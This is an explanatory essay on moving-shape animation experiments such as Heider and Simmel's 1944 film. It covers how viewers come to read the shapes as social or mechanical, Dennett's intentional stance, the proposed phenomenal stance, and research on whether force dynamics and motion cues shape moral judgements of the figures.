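# Moving shapes and moral concern: social and mechanical readings, and the intentional and phenomenal stances

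## What are the moving-shape experiments, and what are the intentional and phenomenal stances?

In moving-shape experiments, people watch simple figures, such as triangles and circles, move about a screen and then report what they saw. Viewers commonly report a chase, a fight or a rescue, although the figures have no faces, limbs or voices. Psychologists use these films to study how people come to see minds in things, since an experimenter can define and vary every movement exactly. The films also bear on moral philosophy. A viewer who sees one shape as a bully and another as its victim may feel something for the victim, which raises the question of whether the viewer is responding to what the victim seemed to want or to what it seemed to feel.

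### The 1944 film

*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) reports the best-known moving-shape experiment. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, psychologists at Smith College in Massachusetts, showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, one section of which opens and shuts like a door. The experimenters cut the shapes from cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate and photographed them after each small movement.

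The large triangle goes into the rectangle (the "house") and shuts the door. The small triangle and the disc appear and move around near the door. The large triangle comes out, fights the small one and wins, while the disc moves into the house. The large triangle then goes in too, shuts the door and chases the disc around the inside until the small triangle opens the door and the disc gets out. The pair close the door on the large triangle and circle around each other outside, touching several times. When the large triangle gets out, it chases them twice around the house. The pair leave the screen, and the large triangle hits the walls of the house until they break. Using words like "fights" and "chases" already assumes a social reading of the film. Heider and Simmel used them anyway because they thought a purely geometrical account would be too complicated to follow.

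Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to each of three groups. The 34 women in the first group were told only to "write down what happened in the picture". All but one described the movements as the actions of living beings. Nearly all of these 33 saw people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. In the story that Heider and Simmel give as typical, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

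The second group, of 36, was told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and then answered ten questions, beginning with "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" In describing the big triangle, 35 of the 36 (97%) used at least one word from a cluster that included "aggressive", "mean", "bully" and "villain". Seventeen called the small triangle brave or something similar. Twenty-seven described the disc as frightened, meek or dependent, and 22 took it to be female. Half the group explained the fight as two men quarrelling over a woman.

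The 97% comes from the second group, who were told to see the shapes as persons and were given part of the plot by some of the questions ("Why did the two triangles fight?"), so it doesn't measure what people see unprompted. Only the first group's reports are spontaneous, and Heider and Simmel give no count of character words for that group. Still, the second group wasn't told what sort of person to see, so the near-unanimity about the large triangle must depend a good deal on how it moves. Viewers mostly called it a bully even when they thought the other two had provoked it. Heider and Simmel attribute this to the way it keeps hitting the small triangle until the small triangle stops moving.

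A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards and answered fewer questions. All but two again saw human actions, but they agreed much less than the forward viewers about who was doing what to whom. Their stories included a prisoner and his executioner, two parents arguing over a child, and a man at odds with Fate.

### Two readings of one scene

The fight outside the house can be described in two ways. In a *social reading*, the viewer sees the movements as actions that one agent directs at another. On this reading, the large triangle comes out and beats the small one until it gives up against the wall. In a *mechanical reading*, the viewer sees the same movements as pushes, collisions or the working of a device, with no agents involved. A large body moves quickly up to a small one and stops on contact, and the small body moves off along the same line. This happens several times, until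 the small body comes to rest against a barrier.

The social and mechanical readings overlap. Heider and Simmel analysed the blow itself in nearly mechanical terms. The large triangle stops at the moment the small one starts moving in the same direction, which gives a strong impression of kinetic energy passing from one to the other, much as in a collision between billiard balls. The social reading adds a motive, since viewers also seem to perceive that the large triangle *wants to hurt* the small one.

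Chasing is harder to describe in mechanical terms because the figures never touch. Heider and Simmel point out that in a chase both figures must appear to move under their own power, so any causation between them is psychological. To read the chase mechanically, a viewer would have to imagine a hidden rod or a magnet. Heider later distinguished more generally between perceiving persons and perceiving things, which Shang, Dong and Chen (2025), in *The rediscovery of Fritz Heider's early social cognition*, describe as a difference in causal pattern. When no person is involved, different circumstances produce different effects, whereas a person keeps the same goal and changes the means to suit the circumstances. A ball that rolls wherever something knocks it fits the impersonal pattern, while the disc inside the house, which darts to another corner each time the large triangle comes near, fits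 the personal one.

Few people give a mechanical reading of this film, but some come close. One woman in the first group wrote almost entirely about a triangle "entering a rectangle" and a circle moving "in circular motion". Her report is geometrical, describing paths more than pushes, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. A clearer case is a patient known as SM, who has damage on both sides of the brain to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. According to Theriault and Young (2014), in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, SM described the film with far fewer social and emotional words than healthy viewers and far more words for movement. The film does consist of shapes changing position, so, as they note, such a description is not incorrect.

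### Dennett's three stances

Most later writers describe this kind of difference using terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

- From the **physical stance**, one predicts from the thing's actual physical state and the laws of nature: when the snow comes, that branch will break.
- From the **design stance**, one predicts from what the thing's parts are for, on the assumption that they work: as the typewriter carriage nears the margin, a bell will ring.
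- From the **intentional stance**, one treats the thing as having beliefs, desires and goals, and assumes that it will act rationally on them. This is how a person plays against a chess computer.

A person playing chess against a computer can use the intentional stance to predict its moves. The player cannot trace the machine's circuits, and its program is too complex to follow. So the player supposes that the machine has certain information (where the pieces stand) and goals (checkmate, winning pieces), works out the most rational move given those, and expects that move. This very often works when no other method does, but it can fail if the machine is badly designed, or if the player has misjudged its goals or is not good enough at chess to find the best move.

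Dennett says explicitly that this strategy involves no claim about what the machine is really like inside. Whether one calls its stored information "beliefs" makes no difference to the prediction. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it. One can also take the intentional stance without deciding whether the computer is conscious or belongs to the community of moral agents.

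That last point is important for moving shapes because it means that someone can attribute goals to a thing without having any moral obligation to it. Theriault and Young use the same chess computer to show this. We attribute intentions to it while we play, but if we got bored with it, we would not mind taking it apart and turning it into a toaster. This is an appeal to intuition, not an experimental result, though most readers will probably share the intuition.

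A viewer who reads the shapes mechanically takes the physical stance when seeing collisions, or the design stance when seeing a device at work. A social reading nearly always involves the intentional stance, but a viewer can take the intentional stance without a social reading, as when a single dot finds its way around obstacles to a target. A social reading needs at least two agents, with one doing something to the other.

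### The phenomenal stance, agency and experience

Robbins and Jack thought Dennett's list left something out. In *The genuine problem of consciousness*, Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff describe a further way of thinking about a complex system, as a conscious being that feels things such as pain or joy, and call it the *phenomenal stance*. On their account, the intentional stance helps people compete and cooperate, while the phenomenal stance has a special role in social bonding and moral thinking. Philosophers dispute whether it is a separate stance. Wyrwa (2025), in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, would replace it with an "affective stance", in which people attribute emotions and moods to a thing.

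The distinction between wanting and feeling is hard to apply to what viewers write. Dennett includes fears among the states that the intentional stance ascribes, so "the circle is afraid" can be just a prediction that the circle will keep away from the triangle. It can also mean that the circle feels something unpleasant. Heider and Simmel did not separate these meanings in their 1944 data. When they asked 36 viewers why the circle went into the house, they put 33 viewers' answers under one heading, which covers both "for protection", a goal, and "frightened by fighting", a feeling.

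Psychologists who study *mind attribution* (ascribing mental states to a thing, whether or not it has them) use a related pair of terms, *agency* (the capacity to plan and act) and *experience* (the capacity to sense and feel). A robot may strike people as high in agency and low in experience, and a baby the other way round. The pair comes from a survey in which people compared various beings on 18 mental capacities. Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral typecasting*, connect agency with being a *moral agent*, a being that can do wrong and be blamed or praised, and experience with being a *moral patient*, a being that can be wronged.

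Theriault and Young treat agency as roughly what the intentional stance attributes, and experience as roughly what the phenomenal stance attributes. This works as a first approximation, but the categories don't match exactly. In the survey results that Gray and Wegner report, desire fell under experience, together with hunger, fear and pain, while agency included self-control, memory, planning and thought. Yet desire is half of Dennett's basic formula of belief and desire for the intentional stance. So finding an effect of "experience" does not by itself rule out the intentional stance, and the interpretation depends on which capacities the participants actually rated.

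### Judging, caring and granting standing

A viewer who watches the film and says "what a nasty triangle" is judging an act, and so treats the large triangle as a moral agent, if only in play. A viewer who feels sorry for the disc treats it as a moral patient. This second response is *moral concern*, which means caring about a thing's welfare for its own sake. A person can make the judgement without feeling the concern. For example, someone can think a chess player's trick was dirty and feel no pity for the opponent who fell for it.

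A thing has *moral standing* if it counts morally in its own right. A person can feel a pang for the disc while being certain that it has no moral standing. Cinema audiences often feel for cartoon characters in this way, and nobody thinks that stopping the projector wrongs the characters. The moral standing that people grant to a thing can also differ from the standing it has, and experiments on viewers can measure only what people grant.

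The 1944 study is almost entirely about judgement. Calling the large triangle a "bully" or a "villain" is a judgement about it. None of the ten questions asked the women whether they felt sorry for the disc, minded what happened to it, or thought it would be wrong to harm it. Calling the disc "helpless" may well go along with sympathy, but Heider and Simmel did not test for sympathy, so their figures do not measure it.

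Measuring concern takes some decisions, since researchers do not agree on a definition. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, a review of research on whom children think people ought to help, describe several kinds of evidence:

- feelings, such as empathy or sympathy when another suffers;
- judgements, for example that someone ought to help, or that a person who failed to help did wrong;
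- behaviour, such as helping or sharing;
- the reasons that people give, which help to separate care for another's welfare from worry about one's own safety.

These measures can give different results. Marshall and colleagues note that both children and adults often judge one way and act another, because helping requires a sacrifice or because nobody around them is doing it. With shapes on a screen, a viewer might report sympathy for the disc but decline to give up a penny for it, or might feel silly but still hesitate to press a button that crushes it. A finding about one measure therefore can't be applied to the others without further evidence.

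### The question

If the social reading makes viewers care what happens to the shapes, it might do so in several ways. Attributing goals might be enough, so that viewers side with the disc once they see it as trying to get away. Or viewers may have to see terror in the disc, in which case the concern depends on the phenomenal stance and the goals matter only as clues to the feelings. Something else could also be responsible, such as the difference in size when a big figure hits a small one. The concern may even come first, and viewers may attribute a mind to the disc afterwards.

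The 1944 film can't be used to distinguish among these possibilities. Every group saw a film that encourages a social reading, no group was told to see the movements as mechanical, and the same movements suggest both the disc's goals and its feelings. A proper test has to show people the same movements under both social and mechanical readings and measure moral concern directly. To find the route to concern, it also has to vary what a figure seems to feel while keeping what it seems to want the same.

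## What makes viewers read the same moving shapes as social or as mechanical?

Viewers read a film as social or mechanical partly because of how the shapes move and partly because of what they know or assume about them. Researchers have mostly varied the movement, and they can say fairly precisely which movements make a dot look alive and which make it seem to have a goal. Fewer studies keep the movement the same and change how viewers interpret it, for example with a label or an instruction.

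### Motion cues

The simplest cue is self-propulsion. A thing that starts from rest with nothing touching it seems to have its own source of power. The psychologist David Premack proposed in 1990 that infants divide objects into those that move by themselves and those that something else has to move. Schultz and Bülthoff (2013) varied how much a single moving dot seemed to propel itself rather than follow Newtonian mechanics, and how alive it seemed varied too. Self-propulsion does little to make a thing seem purposeful, though. A wind-up toy car also starts from rest, but few people would say it is trying to get anywhere.

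Changes of speed and direction strengthen the impression of life. A dot that crosses the screen in a straight line at a steady speed could be a sliding puck. In *Perception of Animacy from the Motion of a Single Object* (Tremoulet and Feldman, 2000), viewers watched a small shape change speed and direction once. They rated it as more alive the more sharply it turned and the more it sped up. An elongated shape also looked more alive if it turned to point along its new path. This is probably because nothing visible caused the turn, so viewers assume the cause is inside the shape. With a wall at the turning point, the same path would look like a bounce.

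Overall speed also matters. In four studies reported in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner found that people attribute more mind to animals, robots and animations that move at about the speed of natural human movement than to faster or slower ones. These attributions included consciousness as well as intention and thought. So playing a film faster or slower can change how much mind viewers see in it, even if the paths stay the same.

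Pursuit brings in a second figure and gives the first one an apparent goal. Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, measured how direct a pursuit has to be before people see it as a chase. They adapted a method from Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009). One disc, the pursuer, heads for another, but it can stray from the straight line to its target by up to some angle on either side. If that angle is *a* degrees, then

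directness = (180 − *a*) / 180.

At a directness of 1, the pursuer always heads straight for its target. At 0.5 it can be off course by up to 90 degrees, and at 0 it can go in any direction. The study used seven levels of directness, and 312 people each watched 84 six-second clips and rated them on a scale from "moving independently" to "chasing". Ratings rose with directness along an S-shaped curve, changing most in the middle of the range and flattening towards the ends.

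A more direct pursuer also stays closer to its target, and people tend to see figures that are close together as interacting. Directness still had an effect when the researchers controlled for distance. They also tested whether viewers were just noticing that the two discs turned at about the same time. In a control experiment with 308 other people, some clips showed a pursuer following an *invisible* target, while a visible disc copied the target's path rotated by 180 degrees. The two visible discs still changed direction together, but the pursuer wasn't heading for the visible disc. In these clips, ratings fell slightly as directness increased, so viewers need to see one figure turn *towards* the other, not just turn at the same time.

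Pursuit differs most clearly from collision in that one figure responds to another without contact. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte studied how people see collisions in the 1940s. In his *launching effect*, one shape moves up to another and stops on contact, and the other immediately moves off. Viewers report seeing the first shape push the second, although both are just patches of colour. If the second shape waits for more than a fraction of a second before it moves, viewers see two separate movements instead. Kanizsa and Vicario (1968) made the second shape move off quickly before the first one reached it, and viewers tended to see it running away. Since nothing had touched it, the second shape seemed to have noticed the first one coming, so its early start suggests something like perception as well as self-propulsion.

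Viewers can read contact between shapes as social, as the blows in the 1944 film show. In a second experiment by Varrier and colleagues, with 319 people, two discs wandered about, charged at each other and touched. Viewers rated slow charges as closer to playing and fast ones as closer to fighting. The researchers had told them that the discs stood for children in a park, and the scale offered only social interactions, so nobody could report a mere collision. The result shows that speed affects *which* social reading people choose. This matters for a study of moral concern because a film of two friends playing contains no victim.

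The shapes seem to matter less than how they move. Berry and colleagues (1992) distorted the figures in Heider and Simmel's film, and viewers still described them in human terms. Pointed figures have some advantage over discs in a chase, because people can see which way the figures are facing.

### The Frith-Happé animations

Many later experiments use a standard set of twelve silent films, the Frith-Happé animations, which Abell, Happé and Frith introduced in *Do Triangles Play Tricks?* (2000). Each film shows a large red triangle and a small blue one. There are three types:

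- **Random:** the triangles drift about or bounce off the walls, and neither responds to the other.
- **Goal-directed:** one triangle responds to what the other does, for example by following it or fighting with it.
- **Theory of mind** (psychologists' term for working out what others think, want and feel): one triangle acts on what the other seems to have in mind. In "coaxing", the large triangle tries to get a reluctant small one to go outside. In "mocking", the small one imitates the large one behind its back.

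Viewers typically describe the random films in terms of movement, the goal-directed ones using actions such as chasing, and the theory-of-mind ones using mental states, such as trying to persuade or trick. Researchers score the descriptions for how much intention viewers attribute to the shapes, and often use the scores to compare groups. People with autism report social interactions in such films less often.

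The three types are useful for checking that viewers can tell an interaction from aimless motion. They are less useful for studying the effects of a social reading, because the triangles move differently in each type. If people felt more for the small triangle in "coaxing" than in a random film, its hesitant movements could be the reason, rather than the social reading. Random films also aren't quite the same as mechanical ones. Triangles that bounce off walls suggest collisions, but triangles that drift suggest no particular cause, so a viewer who presses "not social" may mean either mechanical or aimless motion.

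### Changing the reading and keeping the movement

Changing what the shapes are called can change how viewers read the same film. Sobel and Sims (2023) showed people Frith-Happé animations and called the triangles humans, robots, dogs or shapes, depending on the group. Viewers then rated how lifelike, intelligent, intentional, emotional and thoughtful the triangles were. The "humans" group gave higher ratings for mental qualities than the "shapes" group. It also rated the triangles as more lifelike and emotional than the "robots" and "dogs" groups did, but its ratings for intention and cognition were not significantly different from theirs.

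One interpretation is that the movement shows viewers what the triangles are trying to do, whatever their label, while whether viewers attribute emotion to them depends more on what they think the triangles are. The result is consistent with this, although a nonsignificant difference may still be real. Alternatively, viewers could have answered the emotion questions partly from general knowledge, without seeing anything different in the film, since everyone knows that people have emotions and most people doubt that robots do.

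Free descriptions might help here, since viewers would mention emotions only if the film brought them to mind. Hinojosa's *Social Attributions of Moving Shapes* describes a project to code about 2,500 answers to "What happened in the video?" from viewers who saw the triangles under the same four labels. The 2026 abstract gives no results.

The "humans" label has a further problem in a study of moral concern, because people think that human beings count morally. A viewer who minds what happens to a triangle called a human may be thinking of the human it stands for. The same goes for the story about children in a park. In both cases the experimenter changes the figures' apparent moral standing along with the reading. A "shapes" label gives viewers no reason for a social reading, but it doesn't prompt a mechanical one either, and responses to the 1944 film show that viewers hardly need a reason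 to read shapes socially.

Background pictures can have a similar effect without words. Wheatley, Milleville and Martin (2007), in *Understanding Animate Agents*, scanned people's brains as they watched a moving shape against different backgrounds. A spinning shape might look like an ice skater against one background and a toy top against another. Regions that earlier research had linked to social understanding were more active when people took the shape to be alive. Areas of the "mirror system", which is active both when people act and when they watch others act, responded to the moving shapes under either interpretation.

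The movement is the same in this design, but the rest of the screen differs. A scene has its own associations, some pleasant or sad, and gives viewers a specific object to imagine. The contrast is also between alive and not alive, which is less than a social reading requires, because a lone skater isn't doing anything to anyone.

Martin and Weisberg's earlier brain-imaging study, *Neural Foundations for Understanding Social and Mechanical Concepts* (2003), came closer to the comparison needed here. It used short films of simple shapes that looked like either social scenes or mechanical ones, such as billiards. The social films produced more activity in regions involved in recognising faces and living things, and in the right amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which play a part in emotion. The mechanical films produced more activity in regions involved in recognising tools. The activity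 in emotional regions is suggestive for the question of moral concern, but the two kinds of film showed different movements, so the study can't show that reading the shapes as social caused it. Amygdala activity also doesn't mean that viewers felt sorry for the shapes.

What viewers attend to can affect how they respond to an animation, even when the animation itself stays the same. Tavares, Lawrence and Barnard (2008), in *Paying Attention to Social Meaning*, told people before each animation to attend either to how the figures behaved towards one another or to the spatial properties of their movement. Brain regions involved in social perception were more active when people attended to behaviour. But attention also complicates the design, because someone tracking distances and angles has less attention left for what happens to the small triangle, and might care less about it for that reason.

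Telling viewers to describe a film in purely physical terms also restricts their vocabulary. A person can follow the instruction by writing "the large triangle moved right until it met the small one" and still see a bully. The description shows that the viewer followed the instruction, but reveals little about what the film looked like to them. An experimenter who uses this method needs a separate check on the reading, such as asking afterwards whether the shapes seemed to be interacting. The method also makes the experimenter's wishes fairly obvious, so a viewer who has just described the shapes in physical terms may feel embarrassed to admit sympathy for one.

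### When viewers of the same film disagree

People sometimes read the same film differently without any prompting. The largest dataset on this comes from the Human Connectome Project, an American study that collected brain scans and test results from a large sample of healthy young adults. *Seeing Social* (Varrier and Finn, 2022) analysed scans of 1,049 of them, aged 22 to 37, who had watched ten 20-second films. They were told to decide "if the shapes are having a mental interaction or not". After each film, they pressed a button for a mental interaction, a random one or "not sure".

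Seven of the ten films were shortened Frith-Happé animations, three of the theory-of-mind type and four random. The other three came from Wheatley and colleagues. The set included no goal-directed films, in which the triangles simply follow or fight each other and viewers might disagree more.

Viewers hardly disagreed about some films. In one comparison, 886 people saw "coaxing" as social and 6 saw it as non-social, while 16 saw "billiards" as social and 876 saw it as non-social. Even the most divided film, "random mechanical", which shows four circles, a triangle and a long rectangle, had a clear majority reading. Among the 777 people in the brain analysis who gave a definite answer, 670 called it non-social and 107 (14%) called it social.

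Viewers also leaned slightly towards the social answer. Across 823 people, an average of 52.9% of each person's definite answers were "social", although the designers had meant half the films to be social. People were unsure about 9.4% of the random films and only 2.7% of the social ones, as if reluctant to rule out an interaction. Varrier and Finn suggest that evolution may have favoured this bias because missing a real social signal does more harm than imagining one. However, the bias is small, and ten films are a weak basis for a general claim about human perception. The task also asked people to look for mental interactions, which could have encouraged them to find some. Varrier and Finn acknowledge that this may have contributed but doubt that it explains the whole effect.

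Part of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. About two months later, 240 of Varrier and colleagues' viewers returned and rated new clips. A person's own earlier curve predicted their new ratings better than the average curve of everyone else did. Some people consistently needed a more direct pursuit than others before they saw a chase. Those who saw chases readily were only slightly more inclined to see fights, so how readily someone sees an interaction only weakly predicts how hostile it looks to them.

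It is less clear which people have low thresholds. In the Connectome data, people with more anxiety, low mood and social withdrawal gave "social" answers slightly more often (the correlation was 0.10, which explains about 1% of the variation). In the chase experiment, extraverts, less agreeable people and people who reported fewer problems with communication saw more interactions. Loneliness did not predict how many interactions people saw. Francesca Happé, one of the designers of the triangle films, commented in The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels* that the Connectome findings "might suggest we should routinely measure anxiety and depression" in such research. That would be a sensible precaution, but with so small a correlation it wouldn't explain much of why people disagree.

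When viewers disagree about the same film, researchers can compare social and non-social readings without changing the film or the instructions, as they would have to if they used labels or background pictures to prompt each reading. Varrier and Finn looked for brain activity associated with the reading itself by comparing people who called the film "random mechanical" social with people who called it non-social. They then checked the result against two other comparisons that used different films. Of 268 brain regions, 70 were more active with a social reading in all three comparisons, and none were consistently more active with a non-social one. Overall, viewers' reports also accounted for the activity better than what the designers had intended. However, the researchers did not assign viewers to a reading, so the 107 who saw an interaction may differ from the 670 who didn't in other ways,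 including how readily they sympathise with anything.

### Perception or inference?

How much an instruction can change viewers' reading of the film depends on whether they see a chase directly, as they see a colour, or infer it from the movements. Telling them that there is no chase will not stop them seeing one, but new information or a different way of thinking about the film should change an inference.

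The best evidence that the social reading is a perception rather than a judgement comes from experiments in which it interferes with the viewer's task. Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010), in *The Wolfpack Effect*, had people steer a disc around a screen full of small darts. When the darts moved at random but kept pointing at the disc, they looked like a pack hunting it. People steered differently as a result, even though where the darts pointed had no bearing on the task. This is hard to explain as a considered judgement, since a person thinking it over would have ignored where the darts pointed.

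The impression also persists when viewers don't believe it. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that writers often cite Heider and Simmel's experiment to illustrate the claim that people can attribute mental states to a thing without believing that it has them. The films are like optical illusions in which two lines can still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. If viewers still see a fight when they know they are watching cardboard triangles, a reminder from the experimenter is unlikely to change much.

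Brain imaging gives less clear support. *Perceiving Social Interactions* (2017) reports that a region towards the back of the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the brain, is sensitive both to whether two agents are interacting and to what kind of interaction it is. Varrier and Finn found that brain activity for the films "coaxing" and "billiards" began to differ in some regions within about two seconds, whereas viewers in a separate online study typically took about three and a half seconds to decide. The early difference could mean that the visual system detects the interaction before the viewer decides. But the two films show different movements, and everyone saw "coaxing" first and "billiards" second. Varrier and Finn statistically removed the effects of brightness and the overall amount of motion, but other differences between the films remain.

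The effects of labels and backgrounds seem to support the view that these readings depend on inference. *Mental inference* sets out how such inference could work. In its account, viewers consider different kinds of mind that an agent might have, ask how well each would explain the movements, and use Bayes' rule to weigh the possibilities. In an experiment with short films in the style of Heider and Simmel's, people accurately inferred agents' mental capacities from a few seconds of movement.

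The same reasoning can be applied to social and mechanical readings. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after watching = odds before watching × how many times more likely the movements are on a social reading.

A label or an instruction should have most effect on ambiguous films. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct chase is 50 times more likely if one disc is really pursuing the other. A viewer who starts at odds of 10 to 1 against pursuit, perhaps because of what the experimenter said, still ends up at 5 to 1 in favour. If a vaguer movement is only twice as likely on a social reading, the same viewer ends up at 5 to 1 against, while someone who started at even odds ends up at 2 to 1 in favour.

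This account doesn't settle the dispute by itself, because the visual system might do much the same calculation automatically. The dispute is about whether people's knowledge and intentions can alter the result. Ratings are poor evidence here, as Varrier and colleagues admit, since they reflect both what a person saw and how they decided to answer. They propose using the "blindfold test" of van Buren and Scholl (2025), in which some people watch the films and others only read descriptions of them. If both groups give the same ratings, the experiment hasn't shown that seeing the films contributes anything beyond reasoning. Varrier and colleagues expect the groups to match for very direct and very indirect chases, which are obvious even in words, and to differ for those in between.

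Perception and inference probably contribute to different parts of the social reading. People seem mostly to see, rather than infer, that one disc is chasing another. In the chase experiment, the fitted curves for all 312 viewers were at or above the midpoint of the scale at full directness, although the story about children in a park and the question about chasing will have encouraged this reading. Viewers' ideas about who the figures are and why one is chasing the other seem much more open to suggestion. Heider and Simmel's viewers saw a fight and then interpreted one figure as a jealous man, and "coaxing" makes sense only if the viewer imagines a reluctant child or something similar.

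An instruction is therefore likely to change the story viewers tell about the shapes more easily than whether they see a chase. If the pursuit is very direct, many viewers given a mechanical instruction will probably still see a pursuer and its target. If these viewers then care about the target as much as viewers given a social instruction do, the experimenter can't conclude that the reading makes no difference, because both groups may have read the film in much the same way. Ambiguous films avoid this problem, but the social reading they produce may be too weak to make viewers care about the shapes.

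## Do viewers judge moving shapes as doing right or wrong?

Heider and Simmel's viewers judged the large triangle harshly. Calling something a bully seems to require a social reading, because a bully means to hurt someone. But some psychologists have argued that such judgements start from the pattern of forces on the screen, such as which body pushes and which was already moving. A mechanical reading also includes that pattern, so if these psychologists are right, people could begin to disapprove of a shape before they attribute any mind to it.

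### Force dynamics

The idea comes from linguistics. In 1988 Leonard Talmy pointed out that words like "make", "let", "prevent" and "despite" describe events in terms of opposing forces. If we say that a gate stayed shut despite the wind, we represent the gate as tending to stay at rest and the wind as pushing against it too weakly to open it. Talmy called this way of representing events *force dynamics*.

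Phillip Wolff (2007) developed a psychological model of how people recognise causes and tested it with animations of fans blowing on a boat in a pool. The model uses three facts about an event: whether the boat tends to move towards a certain place on its own, whether the fans push with or against that tendency, and whether the boat gets there.

- **Helping:** the boat is heading for the place, the fans push the same way, and it arrives.
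- **Preventing:** the boat is heading for the place, the fans push against it, and it doesn't arrive.
- **Causing:** the boat is not heading for the place, the fans push against its tendency to rest or go elsewhere, and it arrives.

Nagel and Waldmann (2012), in *Force dynamics as a basis for moral intuitions*, propose that people evaluate an interaction by the forces they see in it. The viewer first picks out a body that tends to move or stay at rest, then sees another body work against that tendency. By default, the viewer evaluates the interfering body negatively. Nagel and Waldmann tested this with schematic interactions and report that the forces predicted how people evaluated the things taking part. They connect the default to the moral norm against interfering with other people's interests.

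The proposal explains much about the 1944 film, in which the large triangle does most of the interfering. But the small triangle and the disc also interfere when they shut the large triangle in, and viewers didn't call them bullies for it. Other information, such as who has just been chasing whom, must therefore override the default.

There is also the obvious objection that nobody disapproves of a wall for stopping a ball. Nagel and Waldmann could reply that a norm about interests applies only to things that seem to have interests, so a body's tendency would have to look like an interest before the norm applied. But the two are hard to tell apart when a shape moves by itself. If a disc keeps making for a gap, a viewer can describe it as tending in that direction or as wanting to get out, and a viewer who says it wants to get out has already taken the intentional stance. A clearer test would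 use a tendency that is plainly physical, such as a ball rolling downhill until another ball stops it. If viewers still disliked the ball that did the stopping, forces alone would be enough for a negative evaluation, although disliking something is a weaker response than thinking that it has done wrong.

### Motion, contact and perceived causes

Other experiments have tested which features of a movement make an act seem worse. In *Moral Kinematics*, Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin (2012) varied motion and contact. They reasoned that both affect who seems to have caused an event, and so should affect who gets the blame. In their first experiment, people watched abstract videos in which one thing came to harm. They judged it worse to act directly on the victim than on the harmful object, and worse to set an object moving than to redirect one already moving. A second experiment showed that the amount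 of motion and contact mattered as well as their presence. In a third, the first experiment's results also held for written moral dilemmas.

The contrast between setting an object in motion and redirecting it resembles the standard trolley problem, in which many people accept diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five. Philosophers usually explain such judgements with principles about intention or rights. Iliev and colleagues suggest that general-purpose thinking about physical causes plays a larger part in them than moral psychologists had assumed.

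De Freitas and Alvarez (2018) showed people an ambiguous car collision that ended with a person injured, and changed what they saw as the cause without altering the main event. They used an illusion that Scholl and Nakayama (2002) had demonstrated with plain discs. If one disc slides over another until they overlap completely, and a disc then moves off on the far side, people usually see the first disc pass across the second. But if an unmistakable collision happens nearby at the same moment, most people see the ambiguous event as a collision too. When similar visual context made a car look more like the cause of the injury, people's moral judgements changed accordingly.

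Small changes in how long the irrelevant context lasted, or in its timing relative to the main event, altered viewers' moral judgements as they alter perceived causes. The context affected several kinds of moral judgement, but it had no effect when De Freitas and Alvarez disrupted viewers' processing of motion. Someone reasoning carefully about blame would have ignored the context, so the experiments are good evidence that vision can influence moral judgement without people noticing.

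Their title, "Your visual system provides all the information you need to make moral judgments about generic visual events", claims more than the experiments establish. Viewers could see a wrong in the display only because they already knew that cars have drivers and that being hit by a car hurts. If the display showed a triangle and a disc, viewers would have to supply both the driver and the injury themselves.

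Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Moral dynamics* that viewers use visual features to infer what an agent had in mind and what causal role it played in the outcome, then assign blame based on these inferences rather than directly on the features. They built a computer model that combines an intuitive theory of physics with an intuitive theory of mind, and tested its predictions in three experiments with animated interactions. In the model, effort is evidence of desire, so an agent that goes a long way to push another into danger probably wanted to do so. The agent's causal role depends on whether the harm would have happened if the agent had not acted.

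This seems the better account, because the same feature can count for or against an agent. Crossing the whole screen to push a disc into a fire looks worse than nudging it in from close by, but crossing the whole screen to push it out of the fire looks better. In both cases, the distance is good evidence of how much the agent wanted the result. Speed also affects judgement at least partly through the mental state that viewers infer. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) found that people who watched video of a violent act in slow motion thought it more intentional than people who watched it at normal speed, partly because the person seemed to have had longer to think.

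De Freitas and Alvarez's findings are compatible with this account, since their illusion changes the causal role. People may still make a purely force-based judgement when they are too busy to think about intentions. In *A non-mentalistic cause-based heuristic in human social evaluations* (2013), Buon and colleagues asked adults, some of whom were also doing a demanding verbal task, to evaluate characters in schematic cartoons. Those with the extra task relied on who had caused the harm and took little account of whether it was deliberate. However, the cartoon characters were people, so viewers did not have to decide whether they were agents.

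### Babies and the hill

If people evaluate shapes through such simple processes, they might start doing so early in life. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) reported that they do. Babies watched a puppet show in which a wooden shape with large eyes tried to climb a hill and failed. On its next attempt, either one shape (the helper) pushed it to the top from behind, or another (the hinderer) pushed it back down to the bottom. After the babies had seen both events repeatedly, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 of the six-month-olds reached for the helper.

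Babies might have reached for the helper because they liked it or because they wanted to avoid the hinderer. To test this, Hamlin and colleagues paired each shape with a neutral one that had not interacted with the climber. In each age group, seven of eight babies chose the helper over the neutral shape, and seven of eight chose the neutral shape over the hinderer, so babies seemed both to like the helper and to want to avoid the hinderer.

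A control condition replaced the climber with an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Babies then showed no reliable preference between the shape that pushed it up and the shape that pushed it down. This counts against the idea that babies simply like upward pushes. But it doesn't show whether they were responding to goals or to forces, because an object that never moves by itself has neither a goal at the top of the hill nor a tendency to go there. Nagel and Waldmann's proposal would predict this result, and so would an account in which the babies understood what the climber wanted.

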